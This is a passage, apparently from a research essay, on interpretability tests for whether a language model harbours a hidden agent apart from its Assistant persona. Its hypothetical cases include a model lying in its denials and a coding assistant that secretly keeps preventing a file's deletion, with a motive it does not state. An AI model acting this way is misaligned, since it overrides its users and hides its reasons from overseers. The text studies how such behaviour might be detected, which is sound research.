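Researchers could test the coin-flip result further by rerunning the model with one thing changed. Marks and colleagues describe a direction in models' internal activity that runs from Assistant-like characters to others. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end makes it respond as if it were not an AI. Researchers could apply this push while the model continued the user's message. If "heads" and "tails" became equally likely, the preference probably came from the Assistant. If the model still favored the outcome that avoided the poisoning task, something else in the network would have to be causing the preference, and a hidden agent would become more plausible.

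Researchers could also test whether a denial came from Alice lying or from Bob not knowing the answer. If Alice is lying, her knowledge of the Olympics and features related to deception should both be active during the denial. If the model has switched to Bob, forcing it to remain Alice should produce an honest answer. Either result would explain the deception without assuming an agent beyond the personas.

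The best test would change a belief that only the suspected agent could use. Suppose a coding assistant keeps preventing the deletion of a certain file, although its reasoning contains no wish to keep it. Researchers might find a part of the network that seems responsible and tell only that part that a perfect backup exists. If something there wanted to preserve the contents, it should now allow the deletion, and it should protect the file again if told that the backup was about to disappear. A routine triggered by the file's name should protect the file throughout. Researchers could also block the usual method of protecting the file and see whether the suspected agent found another.

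The Assistant's own reasoning would also matter. If the news about the backup immediately became available to it, the two sets of beliefs would be connected, and there might be only one agent, with a motive it doesn't mention. If the news changed only what happened to the file, while the Assistant kept planning as though there were no backup, the case for two agents would be much stronger. This would be like showing a fact to one hemisphere of a split-brain patient without any risk of cross-cueing.

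Kamath and colleagues did something similar on a very small scale when they changed the colour signal to a few attention heads. Giving a whole belief to only one part of a network would be much harder, because the information might spread to other parts. Removing a part can also give misleading results. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops working, a later one sometimes takes over, so behaviour that survives the removal isn't necessarily the work of a determined agent.

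Interventions can also simply damage a model. When Herrmann and colleagues strengthened or weakened particular roles during reasoning, three models became more accurate, but the accuracy of a fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, fell from 53.0 to 38.5 per cent. Researchers who stopped a model from protecting the file would therefore need to test whether random changes of the same size also stopped it. If so, they would have learned only that the behaviour was easy to disrupt.
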